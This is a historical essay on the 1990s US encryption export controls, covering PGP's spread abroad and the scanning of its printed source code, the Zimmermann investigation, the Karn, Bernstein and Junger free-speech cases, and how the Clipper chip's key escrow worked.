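Copies of PGP left the United States over the internet without an export license from June 1991, and in 1997 activists made a legal foreign edition by scanning its source code from printed books. By 1994 the program encrypted each message with a 128-bit key, when American software companies could get quick export approval only for 40-bit keys. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, gave PGP away. US Customs investigated him for three years, but prosecutors never charged him. The people involved have since disagreed about details including who exported the program and how the books traveled.

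### What the program did

PGP combined public and shared keys to encrypt private email, as web browsers later did for shopping. It encrypted each message with IDEA, a fast shared-key cipher designed in Switzerland, and encrypted the IDEA key with the recipient's RSA public key. The sender only had to type a short command with the names of the file and the recipient (Zimmermann, 1994, *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*).

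PGP could also sign messages. It computed a short digest of the text and encrypted that digest with the sender's private key, so anyone with the matching public key could check who had written the message and whether it had changed. Users still needed to know that a public key belonged to the person named on it. From version 2.0, they could sign the keys of people they knew, so a stranger could rely on a chain of acquaintances, instead of a company or government office, to vouch for a key.

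Zimmermann used published algorithms to write PGP for ordinary people and grassroots political groups, most of whom lacked the kind of protection already available to large companies. He gave away the source code, which let outsiders check it for backdoors, fix bugs and adapt the program to other computers. According to Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Robert Morris, who had retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that the agency had feared the code would teach many people to write their own strong public-key software.

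### The release in June 1991

Zimmermann rushed to finish the first version of PGP, missing five mortgage payments, because of a clause in a Senate crime bill. The clause called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed it. It was a "sense of Congress" resolution, which binds nobody, and it failed after protests from civil liberties groups and industry, although *The Crypto Wars*, Johnson's popular account of the case, treats it as a sign that Congress was about to require a back door in all encryption. Zimmermann wanted people to have PGP before a binding law could follow.

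Phil Zimmermann was the president and sole employee of Phil's Pretty Good Software, according to *Boulder Man Wants to Keep Out Hackers* (Danish, 1991), a local newspaper column published the week after PGP's release. Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he sent the program to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen, on 5 June 1991. Hoeltje posted it on Peacenet, an internet service for peace activists that was accessible worldwide. Goen put it on many American bulletin boards and on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups.

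At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann, who barely knew what a newsgroup was, believed the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only a note to readers. Usenet computers automatically passed new postings to one another, so the program could reach foreign machines without anyone there asking for it.

Zimmermann therefore did not put PGP on the internet himself, but his friends did so for him. Hoffman (2020), a former manager at Zimmermann's company, wrote in his memoir, *The History of Code is Free Speech*, that the first exporter was almost certainly Hal Finney, the programmer who later set the Netscape challenge. He gave no evidence, and Zimmermann's accounts mention Finney only as a volunteer on version 2.0, which came out more than a year after the Usenet posting.

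Volunteers around the world helped Zimmermann release version 2.0 in September 1992 for MS-DOS, Unix, Amiga and Atari computers, in about ten foreign languages. Zimmermann (1995) admitted in *Author's preface to the book* that very little of his own code remained by late 1994. By then the United States was using export rules to try to keep in the country a program that foreigners had helped to write.

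Zimmermann has credited PGP with helping to evacuate 8,000 civilians during the Kosovo conflict and with protecting witnesses to war crimes in Guatemala. He heard these stories from others and gave few details. They are evidence that the program reached people in danger, but they don't establish that its use was widespread.

### MIT's server and the "international" version

In 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began distributing a version of PGP that settled a patent dispute. RSA Data Security's patent on the RSA method applied only in the United States, and earlier free versions of PGP had probably infringed it. MIT's version used the company's own RSA routines. From 1 September 1994 it also produced messages that older versions could not read, which pushed Americans to upgrade. This gave foreigners who wanted to correspond with Americans a reason to get the new version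 too, but MIT could not legally send it to them.

MIT tried to keep foreign users from downloading PGP. Visitors who logged in to its server had to read a statement about the export rules and answer a series of yes-or-no questions before the server revealed the name of the directory that held the program. The server could still refuse a visitor if it could not verify that the request came from the United States. In letters to journalists, collected on a supporter's website as *Dubois' correspondence*, Zimmermann's lawyer Philip Dubois acknowledged that these barriers failed. Somebody exported the code, and copies appeared on foreign servers.

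Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran an international PGP website, used the exported source code of MIT's version 2.6.2 to build version 2.6.3i. He replaced the RSA company's routines with those from an earlier PGP, which ran faster and had no license restrictions. In *Pretty Good Privacy version 2.6.3i*, Schumacher (1996) warned that the new version was probably illegal to use in the United States, because of the RSA patent, but fine in almost every other country.

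This route required somebody to break the export law only once. Schumacher and others could then copy and improve the code in Norway. But a careful foreign company or university might hesitate to use a program that somebody else had exported illegally, and this gave activists a reason to look for a legal route.

### Why a book could leave the country

MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a book in 1995. Zimmermann wrote in the preface that readers could scan the pages back into a computer, and that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book sold in bookstores. The State Department had already cleared Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, the textbook at the center of its dispute with Phil Karn, for export, and Zimmermann applied for the same ruling.

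Without waiting for the answer, Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, reported in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that foreign booksellers were stocking the book anyway and that his students had scanned all of it. He kept every intermediate file so that he could prove the code came from the book and not from an illegal download. He also delayed publication until he was sure German law allowed it.

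At the end of 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It brought published encryption software under Commerce's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but a "printed book or other printed material setting forth encryption source code" was "not itself subject to the EAR", although the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM was.

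The exception relied on a general exemption for printed matter in section 734.3(b)(2) of the regulations. The list of exempt items in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Items subject to the EAR* (2001) also includes sheet music, calendars and children's painting books. The exception was consistent with the government's reason for controlling encryption software. President Clinton had justified the control by what the software could do on a computer, not by any information it contained. Printed code cannot encrypt anything until someone types or scans it into a computer.

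Officials knew that scanning was possible. In the same rule, the bureau wrote that it was still reviewing scannable printed code and reserved the option to control it, but it had not done so by 2001. The exception for printed code was already in the government's regulations, but Yves Eudes, who covered the PGP scanning project for the French newspaper *Le Monde*, wrote that a federal judge had recently freed printed source code for export. His article circulated in English as *The "cypherpunks" liberate PGP* (1997).

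Some opponents mocked the distinction between paper and disk. Adam Back, a British programmer, put a two-line program for RSA in his email signature under the question "Have you exported RSA today?" Activists printed the code on T-shirts, which they called munitions as a protest. There is no record of anyone being charged for wearing one.

### Scanning 6,000 pages

The largest test of the exemption came in 1997 with version 5.0, which had menus and buttons instead of typed commands. Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., the company Zimmermann had founded, published the source code in 12 volumes in June, before it released the program. A bookstore in Mountain View, California, sold them as three sets, according to *PGP 5.0 source available* (Goldberg, 1997). Five volumes of code common to all computers cost $94, three for Windows $57 and four for the Macintosh $82.

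The company stated its legal position in the license for the code, *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0* (1997), which cites section 734.3(b)(2). It said it wanted independent cryptographers to scan and review the code to confirm that it had no back door. Hoffman was more candid in his memoir, writing that the company's lawyers chose to publish the code as a book because they thought the First Amendment protected books, and that the printers used a typeface designed for scanners.

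Three accounts describe how the books reached Europe. In 1997 The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that Schumacher and other activists had bought them and taken them to Norway, and it quoted Schumacher as saying that Zimmermann and the company "have no part in this". Eudes wrote that activists carried them in suitcases. According to Hoffman, he packed a FedEx box himself and gave it at a meeting to Lucky Green, a cypherpunk, who sent it. Hoffman had little reason to invent his own part, but he wrote 23 years later and made at least one mistake, placing the transfer of encryption controls to the Commerce Department after these events. More than one set of the books may have gone to Europe.

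Exporting the books was legal on any of these accounts. The company's involvement mattered because the regulations also restricted the technical help Americans could give with encryption software abroad, so the license required any foreigner who sent in improvements to confirm that the company's staff had not helped make them.

By late June the organizers were asking for proofreaders outside the United States. Lucky Green told the cypherpunks list that each would get 100 scanned pages and wouldn't need a scanner. To help find mistakes, the company had printed a checksum, a short string of characters calculated from the line's text, next to each line in the books. A computer recalculated the checksum from the scanned text, and if the two differed, someone compared the scanned line with the printed page.

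The checksums also caused trouble because they counted blank space. The books marked each tab with a special character, but a tab could hide the spaces next to it, and text with the wrong number of spaces failed the check. *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, by a volunteer who signed himself Antonomasia (1997), lists other problems. The scanning software treated the text as ordinary English and changed strings it did not recognize, so that "*bn" became "*ten". It also misread some of the checksums. Perhaps 30 percent of the proofreading went to programmers' comments, which have no effect when the program runs. At times the volunteers had no printed pages to check against because somebody had mislaid them.

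More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, according to the project's web page, as quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). They finished at Hacking in Progress, an open-air festival near Almere in the Netherlands. Eudes described a small group in a tent making the last corrections at four in the morning on Monday, 11 August. The source code appeared on a University of Oslo server that day. The trade magazine *PC Week*, in an article that Farber (1997) posted as *Encryption detour discovered from PC week*, noted that shipping the same code on a disk would have been illegal.

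Lucky Green recalled that a government lawyer in Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit argued that foreigners could not successfully retype or scan encryption source code, even for DES. Green was partisan, but if he reported the argument correctly, the Oslo posting proved it wrong.

Foreigners could get PGP 5.0 before the books gave them a legal copy. MIT had offered it to Americans from a restricted server, and a copy reached a Dutch server before the scanners finished. Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997), an article in a computer security newsletter, noted that nobody had claimed the Dutch copy was legal. The legal version also took longer to reach ordinary users, because Oslo posted it as source code. A ready-to-run Windows version was available by early December. Its zipped source was about four megabytes, small enough to fit on three floppy disks.

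The next version went much faster. Schumacher and Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University scanned and corrected some 5,000 pages of version 5.5 in about 100 hours between Christmas and 5 January. Correction took little more than a minute a page, compared with about ten for version 5.0. In a letter that Camphausen (1998) posted as *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, Nijssen attributed the speed to the scanner's new automatic page feeder and to improvements in the books, which now had visible marks for tabs and extra spaces and came with a repair program that seemed to have been tuned for their scanner. He added that they had received no help from the company and would have refused it. In February 1999, *PGP 6.0.2 source is availabile* (Inux, 1999) passed on Schumacher's announcement that volunteers had finished another set.

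Hoffman claimed that the Commerce Department investigated the first shipment. Officials questioned the company's lawyer, Bob Kohn, who told the developers to keep backups at home in case the FBI raided the office. Two weeks later an official called to say that selling a book was legal. Export controls still applied to electronic copies for more than two years afterward, although Hoffman wrote that the episode ended the controls.

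### The investigation

The Customs Service became interested in Zimmermann shortly after version 2.0 came out. In February 1993 two federal agents from San Jose called him, and he assumed they wanted technical advice. Within months a grand jury in California was gathering evidence.

The government's theory was that PGP was a munition, that posting it on the internet amounted to exporting it, and that Zimmermann had either posted it or conspired with others to do so. No court had decided whether an internet posting was an export, and Dubois thought a criminal trial was the wrong place to make new law. He put the maximum penalty at ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, although Johnson gives the maximum prison term as five years.

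In letters to journalists, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, insisted that Zimmermann had meant PGP for US citizens, and pointed to the steps taken to keep it in the country. In 2021, however, Zimmermann wrote that he had wanted it to spread worldwide, especially to people who needed protection from their governments. He had kept quiet during the investigation because saying so would have helped prosecutors prove intent.

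On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case. In a letter reproduced in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996), they said they would not prosecute Zimmermann over the Usenet posting of June 1991. The US attorney, Michael Yamaguchi, extended this to "any individuals" involved in the posting but refused to give reasons. Dubois suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a judge would rule that a posting was not an export or strike down the export law. Popular accounts give MIT Press's book a large part in Zimmermann's defense, but the prosecutors never mentioned it.

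The decision to drop the Zimmermann case left the law unchanged. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, advised anyone planning to offer encryption over the internet to "check with the State Department first", The Irish Times reported in *Zimmermann case dropped*. He and Yamaguchi also cautioned against reading the decision as a change in policy, according to Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Dubois, on the other side of the case, also wrote that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that people who did it would probably face prosecution.

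Dubois also argued that the investigation did harm even without charges. When Zimmermann returned from a trip to Europe in late 1994, customs officers detained him, questioned him without his lawyer and told him to expect the same each time he came home. He had avoided explaining how PGP worked while on the trip, though other American cryptographers routinely discussed technical matters at conferences abroad. The investigation also covered a second person, whose name the defense lawyers never released. When Zimmermann thanked his collaborators in the 1995 book, he left out Finney, who lived within reach of US prosecutors.

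This is good evidence that the case frightened Americans who worked on PGP, but the case did little to stop the copying. Zimmermann thought the publicity had made the program more popular, and Schumacher was in Norway, out of the prosecutors' reach.

In December 1996, the Commerce Department issued a rule that answered the question the case had left open, but only for the future. The rule defined exporting encryption software to include posting it on an internet site that foreigners could reach, unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions to keep them out.

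## Was publishing encryption code protected speech?

In 1994 the State Department ruled that Phil Karn could export Bruce Schneier's textbook but not a disk of its source code. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had already filed a similar suit in California, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, later brought a third. All three argued that the licensing rules violated their First Amendment right to free speech. Karn lost. Bernstein won in two courts, but the higher court withdrew its ruling. Junger won on appeal, where the judges held that the First Amendment protects source code but left open whether the government could still restrict it because of what it does.

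### Why Karn lost

Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* on 22 March 1996. He complained that Karn had come to court only because he could not persuade Congress and the president to change the policy.

Karn argued that the State Department had misapplied its own regulations, because the code on the disk was already in the public domain. The Arms Export Control Act barred judges from reviewing the government's decisions to put items on the Munitions List. Karn replied that this bar covered only the wording of the list, and that a judge could still decide whether a particular disk fell under it. Richey thought this reading was strained, because it would let every exporter who got an unwelcome answer from the department sue over it.

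The Act could not block a constitutional claim, so Richey considered the First Amendment claim. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code on the disk together with the programmers' comments for human readers. In a footnote he suggested that code without comments might not be protected, calling it "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

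He then asked why the government restricted the disk. Officials said they wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages, and nothing suggested that they objected to any idea the code expressed. Courts are more lenient toward restrictions that aren't meant to suppress ideas, so Richey used the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, the government must have the constitutional power to act and an important interest at stake, and it must restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

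Karn answered that keeping the disk in the country protected nothing, because foreigners could get the same algorithms from the book or the internet, and the NSA could already break some of them. Richey refused to consider this argument. He held that the president should judge, as a matter of foreign policy, whether the spread of encryption products would harm the United States. This largely decided the case, because the government never had to show that its controls worked.

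Karn also argued that it was irrational to treat the book and the disk differently. But he had conceded that encrypting something took more time and effort with the printed code than with the disk, and Richey found that a good enough reason for the distinction.

Karn appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. In 1997 the court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules, without overturning Richey's decision. The Commerce Department classified the same disk as a controlled item. Commerce official James Lewis, citing Richey's ruling, told Karn that the new rules fully satisfied the Constitution.

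### What Bernstein wanted to publish

Bernstein's program, Snuffle, was partly a protest against the export rules. The State Department controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short, fixed-length string that can't practically be turned back into the input. Programmers use them to check that nobody has altered a file, for example. Bernstein wanted to show that anyone could easily turn a hash function into a cipher. Feeding a secret key and some changing data into the function produces output that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender hides a message by adding that output to it, and a recipient with the same key can compute the same output and subtract it.

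*Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), the later appeals court opinion, reports that the Snuffle source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one and compiled the result. Bernstein had also written an academic paper about the method and English instructions that translated the code almost line by line.

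Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish the paper, the code and the instructions. It replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for all three. After a long and fruitless exchange of letters, he sued on 21 February 1995. In June the department changed its position on the paper but still held that the rules restricted the code and the English instructions.

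### Bernstein's victories before Judge Patel

Bernstein's case went to Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco. On 15 April 1996, less than a month after Richey's ruling, she refused the government's request to dismiss it. She rejected the government's argument that the First Amendment did not protect ideas written in a computer language. According to EFF, which supported the suit, she was the first judge to hold that source code is protected speech.

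On 9 December 1996 Patel ruled that the State Department's licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires official permission before something may be published. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. She relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and held that national security interests do not by themselves justify a prior restraint.

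Three weeks later the Commerce Department took over the licensing. Bernstein added the department to his suit, and on 25 August 1997 Patel found its rules unconstitutional too. She ordered the government not to enforce the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who used, discussed or published his program.

Patel's reasoning extended to machine-readable object code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains that Patel treated object code as a protected language because it still contains the text of the source program. He objects that programmers hardly ever read object code to learn how a program works, and he denies that the same protection covers AI model weights.

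Her order had little practical effect. Within days the government obtained a temporary suspension, and the Department of Justice announced in *Judge Stays Order in Encryption Case* (1997) that if the order later took effect, it would cover only Bernstein and his program. EFF told supporters that Bernstein would be free to post Snuffle after 8 September. But *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case summary and partial docket from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that Patel suspended the order on 9 September until the appeal was over. Bernstein could probably never rely on it.

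### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's judgment by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion, which Judge Myron Bright joined, relied on narrower grounds than Patel's.

Bernstein had never applied for a license. He asked the judges to strike down the licensing rules as a whole, which lawyers call a facial challenge. Fletcher took the conditions for such a challenge from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a city that required permits for newspaper racks. The challenge is allowed if the licensing scheme gives officials wide discretion and is closely connected to expression. If the scheme also lacks certain procedural safeguards, it is unconstitutional.

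Fletcher's argument depended on source code being a way of expressing ideas. Bernstein had filed statements from cryptographers and programmers, including Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, who used the example of a square root. The definition of a square root does not include a way to find one. An ancient method is to guess, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat. A short program can state this method exactly. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. She did not think it mattered that they could also describe their ideas in English. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but she thought nobody would accept that as a reason to require licenses for economics papers that contain them.

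The government did not seriously deny that cryptographers communicate in source code. It argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine without informing anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler has translated it. More importantly, she rejected the argument that expression loses its protection if it has even a small functional element. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government the power to license speech.

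Fletcher then found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, because the Commerce Department could refuse a license whenever it thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. The government promised that officials would not discriminate between ideas. Fletcher held that this promise did not solve the problem, because people who need a license may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it. She cited the National Research Council's study, in which companies said they had good reason not to complain in public.

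Government lawyers also argued that the rules were laws of general application, or laws not aimed at expression. In the newspaper rack case, the Supreme Court's example of such a law was a building permit requirement, which a city could in theory abuse to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. Fletcher replied that building permits affect speech only occasionally, whereas the encryption rules regularly subjected scientific writing to official review. All three judges agreed that the government's purpose did not matter in deciding whether a rule was a prior restraint. Richey had relied mainly on that purpose in his analysis of Karn's disk.

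The last part of the argument was that the rules lacked safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court had ruled that a licensing scheme must set a short, fixed deadline for decisions, provide prompt review by a judge, and make the censor go to court and prove its case. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. The department had to decide appeals only "within a reasonable time", and no judge could review the result. The rules therefore failed the first two requirements, and Fletcher did not need to consider the third.

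The government's one other possible defense was to argue that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation, which the Supreme Court has suggested may make a prior restraint lawful. Government lawyers did not claim that Bernstein's code came close to meeting this standard, so the judges never had to decide what evidence would be enough.

Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had submitted evidence about it. But she upheld Patel's entire judgment, including the parts that covered encryption devices and object code, because the rules used the same definitions for everything and the judges would have had to rewrite them sentence by sentence to separate out source code.

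### Judge Nelson's dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson thought his colleagues were wrong to treat encryption source code as a text, because he saw it as a tool. He argued that programmers use source code to build an encryption machine because writing object code directly would be enormously slow. He accepted that scholars such as Bernstein sometimes use source code to explain their ideas, but said most people who receive it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing how it works.

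Nelson therefore saw exporting source code as conduct that only occasionally expresses something. The rules covered encryption hardware as well as software and exempted printed articles containing source code, which he took as evidence that the government was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. He would have rejected the facial challenge but let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. If Bernstein had won that way, the licensing system would have stayed in place for nearly everyone else.

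The judges disagreed mainly about whose use of source code counts. Fletcher looked at cryptographers, and Nelson looked at everyone who might receive the code. Fletcher had the better case on the evidence before the court, because the government had submitted nothing to rebut Bernstein's expert statements. Nelson's claim about most recipients is plausible for encryption software in general but weaker for source code, since ordinary users usually take a ready-to-run program, and people who ask for the source are more likely to be able to read it.

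Bernstein's program also suited his argument unusually well, because it was short, incomplete and written to make a point. Karn, by contrast, had told the State Department that his disk was for people who wanted to build encryption into their own applications. Bright, who voted with Fletcher, wrote that Nelson's view had some validity and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

### How Bernstein's case ended

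The Supreme Court never heard the case. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of 11 Ninth Circuit judges, and on 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Procter Hug granted the request in a two-sentence order that also withdrew the May opinion (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). A withdrawn opinion is not precedent, so later judges could adopt Fletcher's reasoning but did not have to.

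Court records show that in January 2000, before the larger panel could hear the case, the Commerce Department issued new rules with a broad exception for published source code. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel on 11 April 2000. In January 2002 Bernstein filed a new complaint against the revised rules. In *Bernstein Second Supplemental Complaint* (2002), he conceded that they restrained his speech in far fewer situations than before but maintained that they were still unconstitutional. Rozenshtein instead writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein and let him post his paper and code.

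At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, said that officials did not want researchers at conferences to send an email every time they changed an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers did not need licenses. Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case without ruling on the new rules. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as writing that Bernstein could return to court if there were a "concrete threat of enforcement" against him.

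According to the Clearinghouse, she ruled on 8 July 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. According to the chronology on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the reason was that the dispute was not ripe, meaning not yet concrete enough for a judge to decide. Either way, the government won the final judgment. Some accounts describe the outcome as a settlement, perhaps because the government's assurances gave Bernstein much of what a settlement might have given him.

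### Junger's appeal

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Commerce officials decided that four of his programs needed a license. They also decided, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print but would need a license for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. Karn had faced the same distinction between paper and disk.

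In 1998 a federal district judge in Ohio, James Gwin, ruled against him. Gwin considered encryption source code inherently functional and no different from encryption hardware. On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed him. Chief Judge Boyce Martin wrote that source code is an expressive way for programmers to exchange ideas about programming, and that the First Amendment therefore protects it.

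Martin did not rule that Junger could post his programs. National security can outweigh the interest in free speech, he wrote, and judges should consider what encryption code can do. But the government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that its rules would materially reduce them, which Richey had not required in Karn's case. The evidence did not settle whether the government could meet this standard, and the Commerce Department had by then changed its rules, so Martin sent the case back to the district court to consider the new ones.

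The law professor Orin Kerr objected that Martin's test would protect almost everything. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr wrote that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, and that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to convey the idea of kicking. If an act counts as speech merely because it carries information about itself, the distinction between speech and conduct disappears. This is a good objection to Martin's wording, but it has less force against Fletcher's argument, which relied on evidence that cryptographers write source code for one another to read, test and criticize.

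### What the courts never decided

Of the two appeals court opinions, only Martin's remained in force. It establishes that source code can be protected speech, but that protection does not guarantee that a publisher will win. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, accepted that the First Amendment covered a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order was aimed at what the code did.

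Neither the Ninth nor the Sixth Circuit ruled on whether the First Amendment protected object code. Only Patel had held that it did, and a district judge's opinion does not bind other judges. Companies such as Netscape sold their browsers as object code, so even if Fletcher's opinion had survived, its reasoning would not have shown that they had a right to export a 128-bit version.

No appeals court decision still in force settles whether requiring a license to export encryption source code is an unlawful prior restraint. Seven years after Bernstein first sued, government lawyers told Patel that the key issue was still whether the Constitution let the government regulate such exports at all. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Defendant's Reply 2002 Summary Judgment* (2002) argued that it did, and Patel dismissed the case without deciding the issue.

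## How was the Clipper chip meant to work, and why did it fail?

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher, while the government kept a copy of the key built into each chip, an arrangement called key escrow. Police with a court order could listen to a call without breaking the cipher. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in April 1993. By early 1996 AT&T, the only company to build it into a finished product, had sold at most 15,000 of its telephone devices, some of them without the chip. Few people wanted a secure telephone if the government held the key. Key escrow outlived the chip because officials could offer easier export approval to software companies that adopted it.

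### AT&T's telephone device

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone's base and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. It cost about $1,000, half the price of the secure telephones that government agencies used. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and export controls did not apply to domestic sales.

In *Clipper Encryption* (1993), a briefing for the National Security Council, FBI director William Sessions described a plan for the government to buy 9,000 AT&T encryption devices for about $9 million, with a new NSA chip in place of DES. The money would probably come from a Justice Department fund of seized assets. AT&T agreed to the change and recalled the DES model.

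Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA drew up the plans in a hurry after learning about AT&T's product. But the agency probably adapted work it already had. John Podesta, a White House aide, told a coalition of companies and privacy groups in July 1993 that the contract for the chip's logic design dated from late 1991. The National Research Council traced the chip to Capstone, a larger NSA program that had been running for years.

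The president directed the attorney general to ask manufacturers to install the chip (White House, *Public Encryption Management*, 1993). Using it was voluntary, even for federal agencies after the government made it a federal standard in February 1994.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a drug dealer in Miami calls a partner in Houston, and both have AT&T's device with a Clipper chip inside.

1. The two devices use a public-key method to agree on a new 80-bit key for this call, the session key. Each displays four characters calculated from the exchange, and the callers can read them aloud to check that nobody is sitting between them.
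2. The Miami chip encrypts the session key with its unit key, an 80-bit key that the factory programmed into that chip and that nobody can change.
3. The chip adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, which the receiving chip can use to detect tampering. It encrypts all 128 bits with the family key, which is the same in every Clipper chip. The result is the access field, officially the Law Enforcement Access Field.
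4. The device sends the access field to Houston. The chip there will not decrypt anything until it has received a valid one.
5. Both chips encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key.

An agency with a court order for the wiretap records the encrypted call. It already has the family key, so it can decrypt the access field and read the serial number. According to *Encryption policy for the global information infrastructure*, the agency then faxes notice of its authority to two escrow agents, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Each sends back one component of the unit key. The agency combines the components, decrypts the session key, and uses that to decrypt both sides of the conversation.

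Each component was a random 80-bit number, and the unit key had a 1 wherever the two components differed and a 0 wherever they matched. For example, the components 1011 and 0110 give the key 1101. One component alone revealed nothing about the key. If the components had instead been the first and second halves of the key, an agent with one half would have needed to search only the other 40 bits.

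The weak point was that the unit key never changed. An agency that obtained it could decrypt every call to or from that device, including any it had recorded earlier. Officials therefore planned to destroy keys when the court's authorization expired and to build decryption equipment that worked only on calls from the authorized period.

### The government's case

According to the National Research Council, administration officials saw three options: do nothing and risk losing wiretaps, support weak encryption that would leave businesses exposed, or support strong encryption with key escrow. Podesta also considered code-breaking, but thought it would cost too much and might be too slow for police who needed to understand a call as it happened.

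Officials presented Clipper as a gain for privacy. Most telephone calls had no encryption, so anyone with a pair of alligator clips could tap them at a junction box. Podesta said Skipjack was 16 million times as strong as DES, a figure that reflects its 24 extra key bits. He also said the chip gave the police no new legal powers. It even added a check on them, since the escrow agents would have a record of each request and a rogue officer could no longer listen in without one.

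The White House did not propose banning other encryption, but it denied that every American was "entitled to an unbreakable commercial encryption product". Podesta expected most people to buy Clipper because it would be secure, easy to use and widely available. Government purchases would help by giving manufacturers an early market. He saw little sense in promoting federal standards that would defeat wiretaps if private buyers adopted them.

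Clipper would have protected callers' privacy better than an ordinary telephone, but less well than the same device without escrow, and AT&T had been about to sell one without escrow.

### Objections to the chip

Skipjack's secrecy caused several of Clipper's other problems. Podesta gave two main reasons for classifying the cipher: publishing it would let people build products without escrow, and it would give foreign adversaries very strong encryption. But classification also kept outsiders from checking it for weaknesses or a hidden back door. The government let five experts inspect it, and they found no shortcut for breaking it, though the National Research Council described their review as limited by time and resources. Kehl and colleagues quote the experts' estimate that it would take 36 years for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was then. The estimate applies Moore's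 law to Skipjack's key, which is 24 bits longer than DES's, at 18 months per bit.

A secret cipher also had to be built into hardware, because a programmer can take software apart and recover the method. Somebody apparently did this to RSA Data Security's secret RC2 cipher in early 1996. Clipper's makers designed the chip to resist such inspection, though estimates of what it would take to defeat its protection ranged from a project for bright graduate students to $50 million. The hardware made the product expensive, while ordinary computers could increasingly encrypt in software at almost no extra cost. Blaze thought this alone would have kept the chip from succeeding in the market.

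Critics distrusted the two escrow agents because both belonged to the executive branch. One of them, the Treasury, also had investigators who could conduct wiretaps, so it might have had to judge requests from its own staff. The rules set no specific penalties for releasing a key improperly, and they stated that violating the escrow procedures was not grounds for throwing out evidence. Whitfield Diffie objected to relying on any third party, since public-key cryptography had removed the need for one.

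Many people also expected escrow to become compulsory. In April 1993 the White House declined to rule out legal limits on other encryption, calling this a question for its policy review. Podesta announced in July that the administration would not propose such a law, but his promise could not bind later administrations. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that if most people voluntarily bought escrowed products, a later ban on other products would be easier to carry out.

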